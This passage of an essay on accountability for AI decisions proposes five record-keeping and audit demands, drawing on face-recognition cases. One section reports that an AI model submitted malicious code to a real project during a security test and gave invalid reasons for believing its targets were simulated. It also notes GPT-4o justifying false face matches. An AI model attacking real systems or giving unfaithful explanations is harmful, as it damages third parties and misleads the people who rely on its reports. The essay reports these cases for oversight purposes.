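Other institutions now use AI to help decide who gets a loan, a welfare payment or urgent medical treatment. If an interpretable model works equally well, as with reoffending scores, I see no good reason to buy anything else. But many newer systems depend on large neural networks that nobody can fully explain. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding such networks towards work that can help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a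 similar change, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

The disputes over face searches suggest five demands that an institution can meet without a full understanding of its model:

1. Record the version and settings. Michigan's witness could not tell which of two Rank One versions had listed Williams. A bank that refuses a loan should be able to name the model it used that day and the score it required.

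2. Preserve the inputs. Arteaga never received the edited probes or the details of the edits. A hospital should keep a scan as the software received it, after any cropping, as well as the original. For a language model, the inputs include its instructions and every document it retrieved.

3. Allow reruns. An affected person's expert should be able to repeat the decision, change one thing and see whether the result changes. This means keeping old versions in working order, which Michigan's automatic updates may not have done. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the expert would have to run each test many times.

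4. Publish error rates for similar cases. NIST's results for clear mugshots said little about the tiny face in the Williams still. The British audit's overall false alarm rate was far lower than the rate for Black women. A benefits agency should likewise publish errors at the threshold it uses, for the groups and kinds of claim it handles.

5. Label explanations by tested faithfulness. GPT-4o justified most false face matches when a prompt asked it to. An institution that gives people an automatically generated reason should say whether anyone has tested that the reason affected the result, and how often it did. If nobody has, the label should say so.

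Investigators already use reruns to study AI agents. After Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a security test, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute replayed the test in simulation (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

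The same incident also supports the demand for labels, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. An investigator who believed those reasons had caused the conclusion would have made much the same mistake as a juror who accepted GPT-4o's explanation of a face match.

The drawback of keeping records is that the inputs are often private. South Wales Police deleted the faces its cameras did not flag to protect passers-by, but then could not check for bias. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record of any decision that counts against someone for as long as that person can challenge it. The institution can then measure error rates by testing on volunteers, as the British audit did, instead of storing everybody else's data.
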